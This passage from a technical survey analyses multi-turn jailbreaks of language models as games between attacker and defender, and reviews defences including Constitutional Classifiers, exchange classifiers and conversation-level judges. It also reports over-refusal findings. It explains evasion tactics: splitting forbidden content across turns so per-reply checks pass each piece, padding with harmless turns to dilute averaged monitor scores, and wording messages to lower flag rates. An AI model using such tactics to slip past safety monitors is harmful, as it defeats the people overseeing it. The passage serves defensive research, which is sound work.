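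Like the toxicity model in the Red Teaming Game, the judge in Park and colleagues' formulation does not receive earlier replies. It receives the goal and the latest reply, so it would never have both halves of the document at once.

### A best response to one defender

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' moves. If one player's strategy is fixed, the other can treat that player's moves as random events with set probabilities. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Adversarial Policies* to attack game-playing programs. They argue that a fixed opponent is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have validated it.

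The attacker's problem then has a solution by the same backward reasoning as a game tree. Jao and Lampinen write the value of a state, under the best choice of messages, as

$$V(h) = R(h) + \gamma \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(h')\big]$$

where $R(h)$ is the judge's score at $h$ and $h'$ is the state after message $q$ and the model's reply. The attacker still maximises at its own moves. At the defender's moves, the equation takes an average where backward induction would take the defender's best choice.

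In the halved-document game, the attacker gains 10 for the whole document and loses 1 per message. Suppose the defender always hands over the first half and tries to refuse the second, but the refusal fails with probability $f$. Once the attacker has the first half, asking for the second has an expected value of $10f - 1$. At the start, the expected value of asking for both halves is $10f - 2$.

| Chance that the refusal fails | Going on, with the first half in hand | Asking for both from the start | Best response at the start |
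|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1.5 | Never ask |
| 15% | 0.5 | −0.5 | Never ask |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 | Ask for both |

The attacker's best response depends on the defender, and it doesn't determine what the defender should do. Against a known attacker, refusing the first half is better once $f$ exceeds 1/9, so at $f = 25\%$ the attacker's plan and the defender's rule do not form an equilibrium.

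Gleave and colleagues' experiments show how narrow a best response can be. They trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by playing one another. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of rounds, while an adversary trained as the blocker won 86% without ever standing up. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99%, so the adversary had been exploiting the way this runner reacted to what it saw. Retraining a robot against its adversary protected it from that adversary, but the same attack method then found a new adversary that worked.

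Something similar happens with language models. He, Wen and colleagues (*Not All Turns Matter*, 2026) trained one attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and another against gpt-oss-20b, both open models. On Llama, the attacker trained against it succeeded on 79.7% of the goals in their HarmBench set, while the one trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0%. An attacker trained against both models transferred better to other models, which makes sense because it had to find a best response to a mixture of defenders, though that mixture was still fixed.

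*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds for letting both sides adapt. In a zero-sum game of one message and one reply, a defender that can always refuse and receive a payoff of zero will answer every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. If any prompt led to a reply worth less than zero to the defender, the attacker would switch to that prompt. Holding either player fixed removes this guarantee, because nothing then moves the pair towards equilibrium.

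As with Ma and colleagues' exploitability figures, training may miss the best response, so a trained attacker's low success rate does not prove that a model is safe. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured this shortfall in games small or simple enough to calculate exactly how much an opponent could gain. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, the learned response to a trained player achieved 93% of that gain. In a larger poker game, against a player who always calls, it achieved only 69%, while a simple method designed for poker achieved 99%. Nobody has an exact figure for a language model. For games with many players, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three responses in different ways and keeps the best, which can narrow the shortfall but may not close it.

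Timbers and colleagues also point out that worst-case loss is a crude measure. By that measure, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can win. For jailbreaks, this would distinguish a model that any attacker can break from one that can be broken only after a long search, which a single success rate at a large budget cannot do.

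### Why the state is the whole history

A process is Markov if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A conversation is not Markov if the state is only the last message, because the same message can get different replies depending on what came before it.

Belaire and colleagues therefore put everything said so far into the state. The probability of a reply made of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is then

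$$P(w_1, w_2, \dots \mid h_t, q_t) = \prod_i P_{\mu}\big(w_i \mid h_t, q_t, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}\big)$$

where $P_{\mu}$ is the probability that the target model $\mu$ gives to each next token. Because a chat model computes its reply from the text in front of it, nothing earlier can influence the reply except through $h_t$. A filter that carries a risk estimate from turn to turn does not break the property either, provided that it computes the estimate from the conversation. A filter that remembers the user's earlier conversations does break it, unless the state includes those conversations too.

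Because the state includes the conversation's history, the attacker hardly ever sees the same state twice. It cannot learn by counting what happened last time, so it has to generalise from similar conversations. Leaving the history out would not make the problem easier. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that a fixed opponent whose moves depend on the history can reproduce any problem with hidden states, and that the number of games needed to learn to do well against such an opponent can grow exponentially with the length of a game. This is a worst-case result, and language models may be much more predictable.

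### What the defender faces instead

The attacker's state includes the forbidden goal, which is missing from the defender's transcript. The conversation is therefore a Markov decision process for the attacker but a partially observed one for the defender, who must act on a belief about the hidden goal.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, turn their earlier formulation around in this way. The defender now chooses the replies and the user supplies the transitions, but the user may be honest or hostile, so the defender has to update its belief with each message. If $b_t$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, Bayes' rule gives

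$$\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} = \frac{b_{t-1}}{1-b_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{P(q_t\mid H_{t-1},\ \text{attacker})}{P(q_t\mid H_{t-1},\ \text{honest user})}$$

Suppose that 1% of users are attackers and that an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send each message. The probability that the user is an attacker rises to 2.9% after one message, 8.3% after two and 21.4% after three. In the halved-document game with auditors, the defender should stop answering when this probability reaches 10%, so it would refuse after the third message even though no single message was strong evidence.

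Nobody knows the last fraction in the formula, because it depends on how attackers behave, and attackers can change. A defender that learns it from a simulated attacker has found a best response to that simulation. That response has the same limits as the attacker's best response to a frozen model. Exact updating is also infeasible when the hidden state is complicated. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026), which concerns systems that retrieve documents and use tools, has a language model keep a written summary as an approximate belief. Removing the summary weakened the defence by 26.4 percentage points, which suggests that the summary held information the latest observation lacked.

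### Which turns earned the reward

An attacker that succeeds on turn five has to work out how much each of its five messages contributed to that success. This is the credit assignment problem. A defender deciding which turns to watch has the same problem.

The simplest scheme scores the conversation once at the end and gives that score to every turn. Other schemes score each reply, and may add up the scores from a given turn onwards. A third approach removes a turn and checks whether the outcome changes. These approaches give different answers for the following invented conversation.

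| Turn | Score of the reply | Final score, given to every turn | Sum of scores from this turn on | Fall in the final score if the turn is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (final turn) |

A defender who goes by the reply scores would watch turns 3 and 5. The removal test points to turn 2, because the last request would have failed without it, even though its reply was harmless. The final score alone cannot distinguish the turns. Park and colleagues show that giving every turn the total for the whole conversation credits later turns with what earlier turns achieved. Summing the scores from each turn onwards avoids this error, so turn 5 gets no credit for what turn 3 achieved. But turn 4 still gets credit for turn 5's score, although it contributed nothing.

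He et al. ran the removal test on real attacks. They deleted one earlier turn, kept the attacker's last message and generated a new final reply. In successful attacks, the new reply was safe for 47.1% of the deleted turns. In failed attacks, deleting a turn made the final reply harmful in 5.9% of cases.

The abstract says only a few turns drive success, but 47.1% is nearly half. That figure may also be too high, because replies vary at random and some final replies would have come out safe on a rerun with nothing deleted. But the test also misses some turns that matter. If either of two turns would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing, so both count as redundant.

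He and his colleagues also used these results to train a defender to respond differently at the critical earlier turns as well as at the last one. The average success rate of three multi-turn attacks fell from 58.6% to 9.0%. When they left out the data on earlier turns, it fell to 9.6%, a difference of about one goal in 160. The training helped a great deal, but the experiment gives little evidence that the data on earlier turns was the reason.

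Jao and Lampinen's work suggests that warning signs may exist before a bad reply appears. For each turn, they computed a discounted sum of later scores, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and found that a simple weighted sum of the target model's internal activations could predict it. Audits that used such predictions to decide which conversations to continue reached peak scores roughly 50% higher than standard audits that processed the same amount of text. Part of that gain came from how they organised the search, since even a version that kept conversations at random beat the standard audit. The predictions also don't identify which turn led to the later scores. The question for look-ahead defences is whether a defender can use such predictions to choose its replies.

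### Attackers who read the replies and attackers who do not

So far, the attacker has chosen each message after reading the last reply. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, contrast this with an attacker who writes every message before the conversation starts. With $g$ for the forbidden goal, the two kinds of policy are

$$\text{adaptive: } q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, H_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-planned: } (q_1,\dots,q_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)$$

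In game terms, a pre-planned attacker makes one move, choosing its whole list of messages at once. An adaptive attacker can send any such list by ignoring the replies, so the best adaptive attacker never does worse than the best pre-planned one. How much better it does depends on how much the replies reveal.

Suppose the defender in the halved-document game gives the first half with probability 0.5 and always gives the second half to anyone who has the first, and that a refusal no longer ends the conversation. The adaptive attacker stops after a refusal, so its expected score is $-1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 3.5$. The pre-planned attacker sends both messages regardless, so its expected score is $-2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 3$. Reading the reply gains the attacker half a point on average because it avoids a wasted one-point message half the time, but it gains nothing against a defender who always answers.

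Feng and colleagues report that their pre-planned attacker succeeded on an average of 80.1% of goals across three target models, with one attempt per goal. In attacks like this, the attacker doesn't respond to the model's replies, though they still affect the conversation because the model computes each new reply from the history. A tester can therefore replay the same messages against a new version of the model, and if a defender changes an early reply, the attacker won't adjust. This attacker did adapt during training, when it learned from a model's replies before it attacked its targets.

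Comparisons between the two kinds of attacker have given mixed results. In Park and colleagues' tests, Feng and colleagues' attacker averaged about the same as an earlier adaptive attacker (86.6% and 86.2%), while Park and colleagues' own adaptive attacker averaged about 98%. How an attacker learns may therefore matter as much as whether it reads the replies.

Zhang and colleagues compared five other attacks under equal budgets and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On all four target models, the two attacks that adapt each message to the conversation so far beat the three that plan ahead. On GPT-4o the adaptive attacks succeeded 67.3% and 59.8% of the time, against 44.7% for the best planned attack. On Llama 3 8B the figures were 45.9% and 39.0%, against 34.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest only that adaptation may be the reason. Their caution is justified, because the five attacks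 differ in other ways and even the planned ones could reword a message after a failed attempt. A cleaner test would run the same attacker with and without access to the target's replies. Measurements of the effective horizon, the number of recent messages needed to reproduce an attack's score, instead show how much of the conversation the target model needs.

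## The case for judging one reply at a time

A multi-turn jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes the forbidden content in a reply. A check that blocks every harmful reply therefore defeats the attack, however long the conversation.

Judging single replies also means the defender no longer has to estimate how many of its users are attackers, as it did in the game with auditors. The judge only has to decide whether a given text would do harm if it got out. Auditors will sometimes be refused a reply, but only because of what that reply contains, never because they asked odd questions earlier. Someone who has spent an hour discussing poisons for a crime novel can still ask which houseplants are dangerous for a cat.

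Judging one reply at a time also takes little compute. Over 20 turns of equal length, a judge that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 210 turns' worth of text, while a judge that reads each turn once processes 20, though storing earlier computations removes much of this difference. A judge of replies can work while the model is still writing, so it can cut off a harmful reply before the user has all of it.

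### Why a safe reply always exists

Two theorems make the argument precise. Both concern a game with one prompt $q$ and one reply $r$, after which a judge gives the defender a payoff $u(q,r)$. A negative payoff means that the reply is unsafe, and a payoff of zero or more means that it is safe. Both theorems assume that the defender can always refuse, and that the refusal $r_{\text{ref}}$ is safe whatever the prompt:

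$$u(q, r_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, train an attacking model and a defending model against each other and analyse the subgame-perfect solution of their game. Every prompt starts a subgame here, so the defender has to reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker would never send. They prove that a defender with such a policy $\pi$ gives only safe replies:

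$$\pi(r \mid q) > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ u(q,r) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

The best reply to any prompt is worth at least as much as a refusal, which is worth zero. A defender who replies as well as possible gives only best replies, because replacing a worse reply with the best one would raise its average payoff. Every reply it gives is therefore worth at least zero.

The attacker's payoff plays no part in this proof, so the theorem doesn't need a zero-sum game, which leaves room for honest users.

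The theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* assumes only a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where the defender must reply safely to every prompt. If any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to it and the defender would get −1. The defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

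Wen and colleagues point out that when the defender's replies vary at random, this second guarantee holds only on average. In an invented example, the attacker always sends a request to which the best reply is a refusal, worth 0. To a different prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give a good answer worth 0.5 seven times in ten and a harmful answer worth −1 three times in ten. The second prompt is worth 0.05 to the defender on average, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Yet an attacker who sent the second prompt five times would have an 83% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium, because a defender who received the second prompt would do better to drop the harmful answer.

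Neither theorem implies that the defender should refuse everything. In the self-play game, a refusal earns zero because it is safe but unhelpful, while a good answer to a harmless question earns more. The equilibrium defender therefore answers harmless questions. The Red Teaming Game and Han and Zhu's game lacked this reward for helpfulness. Leaving it out of training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. The self-play team tested latent adversarial training, the method behind the LAT defence in the 2024 red-teaming study, on Llama 3.1 8B. It almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

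### The whole conversation as one prompt

The theorems cover one exchange, but nothing in them limits how long a prompt can be or who wrote it. The prompt at turn $t$ can therefore be the whole history together with the new message:

$$x_t = (H_{t-1}, q_t)$$

The defender in Wen and colleagues' theorem replies safely to every prompt, including every $x_t$, so no conversation with it, of any length, contains an unsafe reply. This holds even if the attacker plans ahead, adapts, or uses earlier turns to prepare the last one. The guarantee also covers histories containing replies that this defender would never give.

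An imperfect defender gets a weaker guarantee. If each reply is unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever came before it, then the probability of at least one unsafe reply in $N$ turns is at most $N\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a 20-turn conversation has at most a 2% chance of containing an unsafe reply. But $\varepsilon$ has to hold for the worst history an attacker can reach, and a failure rate measured on ordinary conversations or single messages is weak evidence of that.

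The extension also needs the judge to reward the defender for each reply separately. Suppose instead that the defender maximises its total score over the conversation. A harmful reply scores −1, but the user then stays and asks three harmless questions worth 0.5 each. After a refusal, the user leaves. The harmful reply leads to a total of 0.5 and the refusal to 0, so the best-responding defender gives the harmful reply. To keep the guarantee when the defender maximises its total, the penalty for one harmful reply must exceed anything the defender could gain by continuing the conversation.

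### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorems describe an equilibrium but do not show that training reaches it, as the self-play team state in their appendix. Wen and colleagues call the exact solution generally intractable for language models and approximate it by training each side in turn while holding the other fixed.

Measurements on conversations suggest the approximation is still far off. Both teams tested their defenders with X-Teaming, an automated attack that tries several planned conversations for each forbidden goal.

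| Model and test | Before training | After self-play training | After MAGIC training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, self-play team's test | 88.0% | 62.0% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-play team's test | 88.0% | 80.0% | |
| Qwen2.5 14B, self-play team's test | 76.0% | 66.0% | |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wen and colleagues' test | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Wen and colleagues count a goal as broken if any of ten attack strategies works, which raises the reported success rates. When attacks are counted individually, MAGIC reduced the success rate from 50.7% to 43.0%. The same training reduced the success rate of one set of single adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%. Each team describes a training procedure that pits one message against one reply, so training may never have included the long conversation histories that the theorem treats as ordinary prompts.

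The self-play team's argument connecting the theorem to their training also has a gap. They reinterpret some of the extra training rewards as limits on which policies each side may use, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the theorem then applies verbatim, but its proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. Comparing it instead with a defender that refuses only harmful requests would repair the proof, provided that every harmless request has a safe answer.

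Both theorems count a reply as "safe" if the judge scores it at zero or above, so even a converged defender is only as good as its judge. A defender that maximises the judge's score will also learn to give replies that the judge overrates. Wen and colleagues' results may show this. On plain HarmBench requests, attackers succeeded against the untrained Qwen2.5 7B model about 25% of the time, according to both Qwen3Guard, which supplied the training reward, and GPT-4o, which was the judge in a separate test. After training, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4% according to GPT-4o. The two tests may have differed in other ways, and the rate fell under both judges. The self-play team also report gains under judges that had no part in the training.

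A third condition is that any harm is contained in a single reply. The halved document violates it because a judge that scores each half separately passes both. The defender then satisfies the theorem while the attacker gets the whole document, and more training cannot fix this.

The condition becomes weaker if the judge reads the history. The second half now gets a negative score, the defender can still refuse, and the theorem applies again. The defender needs every harm to have some reply that a judge can recognise as the one that causes it. This still fails when the parts arrive in separate conversations. It can also fail when each reply adds so little that none stands out, which is the accumulated risk that conversation-level judges try to track. A refusal also withholds only what the model has not yet written, so if a document leaks in ten parts and the judge recognises it at the tenth,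 the attacker already has the first nine.

### A reply check under human attack

The best practical evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a Claude model with two classifiers, which sort text into harmful and harmless. One read the user's input, and the other read the model's reply as the model wrote it, without the input. The team trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

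The output classifier estimates after every token whether the finished reply will turn out harmful. With $z_\tau$ for its raw score at token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a score into a probability, the estimate after $t$ tokens is, by the end of training,

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. Taking the maximum suits this use because the system cannot resume a reply it has stopped. Stopping in time also depends on ordinary engineering. One tester seemed to have beaten the whole system, but the team found that a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

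For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 took an active part. Each looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Answers were graded against a list of the details that a model without safeguards would give, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as that model. The testers knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. The team estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

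None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half the detail, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. These figures may overstate the attackers' success, because the team found that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

The testers' methods included gradual escalation over several turns, so the test is relevant to multi-turn jailbreaks. But the main results do not separate long conversations from single messages, so they cannot show whether the system held up equally well against both.

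Sharma and colleagues also modelled how an imperfect check affects a harmful project that takes many steps. Their illustrative model gives the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise a partial one. If partial answers were useless, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get them all about 0.6% of the time. So a check on single replies becomes more effective as a project gets longer if every step needs a harmful reply, unlike in the halved document, where none does. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would work on all of them, which is why the bounty targeted it.

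This prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for any public service. Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less compute and had a broader list of permitted content. These raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with them and 14% without them. But the bounty testers had not attacked this version, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons. With the wider constitution from the bounty, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

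### Why Anthropic merged the two checks

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that further testing had found ways past the pair of checks. Each check covered only one side of the exchange, so a harmful exchange could pass if the harm was clear only from both sides together. But evading the checks made the model less useful. In two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and to 49.0%, respectively. The team expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's performance less.

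Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the reply, in small batches as the model writes it, with the conversation as context. They needed no new training method because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. Human testers attacked this system and three others under similar bounty rules, now with eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

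| System | Vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe with exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

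Reading the exchange roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities. Four attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours on average, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours. But the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. Across the three systems that read the exchange, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the old rate predicts about 19. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, but the systems also guarded different models, and the bounty rules changed along the way.

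Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty without a winner is therefore weak evidence that no such attack exists.

The exchange classifier alone used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a smaller classifier that reads all the traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm leads to a closer look, not a refusal. Much of the saving came from elsewhere, since an updated large classifier with better engineering would by itself have reduced compute threefold.

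The first stage of the last system is a probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier.

Training the probe raised a small version of the question about conversations. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to decide at every token. Imagine two replies with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% alarm throughout the shared opening. The team instead weighted each token's error by

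$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\theta}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\theta}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\theta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ. Tokens where the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so it can stay calm through the opening without penalty. A false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight, as it should when one alarm ends the reply.

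Cunningham and colleagues contrast the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but their own rebuilt version of the old pair refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the exchange classifier was introduced. The last system also refused slightly more than the two exchange-based systems before it, but it used much less compute.

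A judge has to see more than the reply. A message-level judge, even with a second one checking the input, missed harm that became visible once a single judge read both, and the two checks were replaced with one. The new exchange classifier still rules on the reply the model is writing, though, and the team describe no risk estimate that carries over to the next turn, so it is an exchange-level judge.

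The bounty questions suit that design. Each of the eight asks for something harmful in itself, so a successful attack ends in a reply that a judge with the right context could recognise as harmful. Questions whose answers were harmful only in combination would test the remaining condition, but neither bounty used any.

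## The case for judging the whole conversation

A check on single replies has nothing to block if an attacker collects the forbidden content in pieces too small to look harmful. A conversation-level judge can add up signs that are each too weak to act on, such as a slightly odd question or a return to a subject the model has already declined to discuss.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that 1% of users are attackers, and that a classifier flags an attacker's message with probability 0.8 and anyone else's with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the flags are independent from one turn to the next. (The numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an unflagged message divides them by four. After $k$ flags in $n$ turns, the odds are

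$$\frac{1}{99}\cdot 4^{\,k-(n-k)}$$

If the classifier flags every message, the estimated probability that the user is an attacker rises from 1% to 3.9% after one turn, 13.9% after two and 39.3% after three. In the earlier game with auditors, the defender should stop answering when this probability reaches 10%, so here it would refuse after the second flag.

A defender can also fix a rule in advance and apply it to three turns.

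| Rule | Attackers stopped | Others stopped | Attackers among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on any flag | 99.2% | 48.8% | 2.0% |
| Block on two flags | 89.6% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Block on three flags | 51.2% | 0.8% | 39.3% |

A message-level judge that blocks whatever it flags follows the rule in the top row, and it gets worse as conversations get longer. Over ten turns it would stop 89% of honest users. A judge that counts flags becomes more accurate with length. If it blocks at the sixth flag in ten turns, it stops 96.7% of attackers and 0.6% of honest users. But it can't block anyone before turn six, and the model keeps answering until then.

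### When the flags are not independent

Real users are more consistent than in the example. Someone writing a crime novel will mention poisons in every message, and the classifier will flag every message for the same reason.

Suppose that one honest user in ten is like this and draws flags at the attackers' rate of 0.8. To keep the honest average at 0.2, the other nine must draw them at a rate of about 0.13. A test on single messages would show the same error rates as before. But 5.3% of honest users now collect three flags in three turns, compared with 0.8% when flags were independent, and the defender's belief that a user with three flags is an attacker is 8.8% instead of 39.3%. The repeated flags mostly show that the user has a sensitive subject, as both novelists and attackers do, so a defender who multiplies the odds by four each time is counting the same evidence three times.

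The figure of 0.8 describes only how attackers behave now. If they learn to word their messages so that only half are flagged, blocking on three flags stops 12.5% of them. If they get the rate down to 0.2, their messages are flagged as often as everyone else's, and the estimated probability that they are attackers stays at 1% on average, however long the conversation runs. But they still have to obtain the content, and some goals are hard to approach in ordinary-looking steps.

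An attacker can also keep the score at or below 3.9% by following every suspicious message with a harmless one, because the formula counts each harmless message as evidence of innocence. The defender could stop harmless turns from lowering the score, but then honest users' scores could only rise. If one in five of their messages were flagged, they would reach three flags after 15 turns on average.

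### Why an average of turn scores fails

Many services already have a score for each message, and the obvious way to judge a conversation is to average them. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, explains why that cannot work. If every turn has the score $s$, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\frac{\sum_i s\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s$$

so 20 suspicious turns score the same as one. More generally, an average never exceeds the highest score in it. If the alarm threshold is 0.7 and no message scores above 0.5, the alarm never sounds. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help, since a conversation consisting of a single such message would then set it off.

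Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + 0.15\,(c-1)$$

Here $m$ is the share of turns that match any suspicious pattern and $c$ is the number of different kinds of pattern matched. The formula also adds bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-repetitions, and caps the total at 1. Four turns at 0.5, all of one kind, now score 0.95. Because $m$ is an average, padding still works to some extent. Adding twelve harmless turns around the same four messages lowers the score to 0.61, below the threshold, unless a bonus applies.

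On 10,654 conversations, this formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 1.2% of the harmless conversations. The test suited the formula, because Corll composed nearly all the attack conversations from sentences that fitted the pattern categories. On two outside collections, where attackers use ordinary language, it caught no attacks, because the individual turns scored zero and so did their sum.

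Adding up scores across turns can also be redundant. *HRGuard* (2026), a defence against users who manipulate a system through the relationship they build with it, blocks on a high turn score, a high cumulative score or certain fixed triggers. Results were essentially the same with the turn score alone, the cumulative score alone or both, because the attackers' single turns already scored far above the thresholds. That comparison re-applied the rules to recorded conversations without rerunning them. Still, the two cases suggest that adding up scores helps only when single turns carry some signal but not enough on their own.

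A judge can also learn how turns relate to each other without first reducing each turn to a single number. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that turns each message into a vector and trains a second network to read the sequence of vectors. The second network can optionally refer back to particular words. On 14,038 conversations, the classifier caught 92.1% of jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the vectors made detection significantly worse.

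Evidence from inside the protected models also supports judging the whole conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measures how well a direction in a model's internal activations separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. Separation improved towards the later turns, and deleting the history or squeezing the conversation into one message generally made it worse. Part of the improvement over time may come from the later messages alone, since attackers tend to become more explicit, as the paper suggests.

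A defence can judge the whole conversation without waiting for it to end. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that a monitor can update its risk estimate after each turn and trigger a closer check when the estimate passes a threshold. The designs that follow all work turn by turn, but they differ in what information they keep from one turn to the next.

### Rereading the transcript with explicit reasoning

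The most direct design stores nothing between turns. At every turn, a language model rereads the conversation and writes an interpretation of what is happening before the assistant replies.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called STREAM. A small separate model reads the dialogue and, if it detects signs of malicious intent, attaches a warning to the user's message. The protected model receives the warning with the message and either answers or refuses. To create training data for the small model, human raters marked each turn of 2,177 dialogues from known attacks for attack intent, category and severity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to fit the ratings.

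On GPT-4.1, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 83.3% to 40.7%, while the best of five existing moderators, used in the same way, reduced it to 66.0%. Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, but X-Teaming's only fell from 100% to 90%. On the two other protected models, average success stayed above 57%. The training data may be one reason. The raters knew the attacker's goal from the outset, so they could recognise an innocent-looking opening as part of an attack. A moderator doesn't know the goal and can't work it out from some openings.

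*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026; a different 2026 paper uses the same name) builds the reasoning into the protected model itself, which goes through four steps before each reply.

1. It lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, from a fixed set of 11, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority.
2. It writes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is an attacker, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
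3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers within limits at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

The two competing cases play the role of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which compares how well each kind of user explains the messages. A judge that looked only for signs of attack would confuse the novelist with the poisoner, because both show such signs. Miah and colleagues found that the rating for the honest reading affected decisions in the ambiguous middle range.

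TRACE is a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 4,000 attack conversations from five attack methods, 2,400 ordinary dialogues and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, with each turn labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was then refined with reinforcement learning, where the penalty was 0.4 for a risk score one step too low and 0.2 for a score one step too high. The test compared TRACE with six other defences against seven attack methods, using 120 forbidden goals that were not used in training. Two of the attack methods were also new to TRACE, and the table shows their results separately.

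| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Success of the five attacks TRACE trained on | Success of the two new attacks | Harmless requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 64.6% | 93.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 48.3% | 33.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.7% | 31.2% | 90.3% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 30.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 37.9% | 78.8% |
| Neural barrier function | 49.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |
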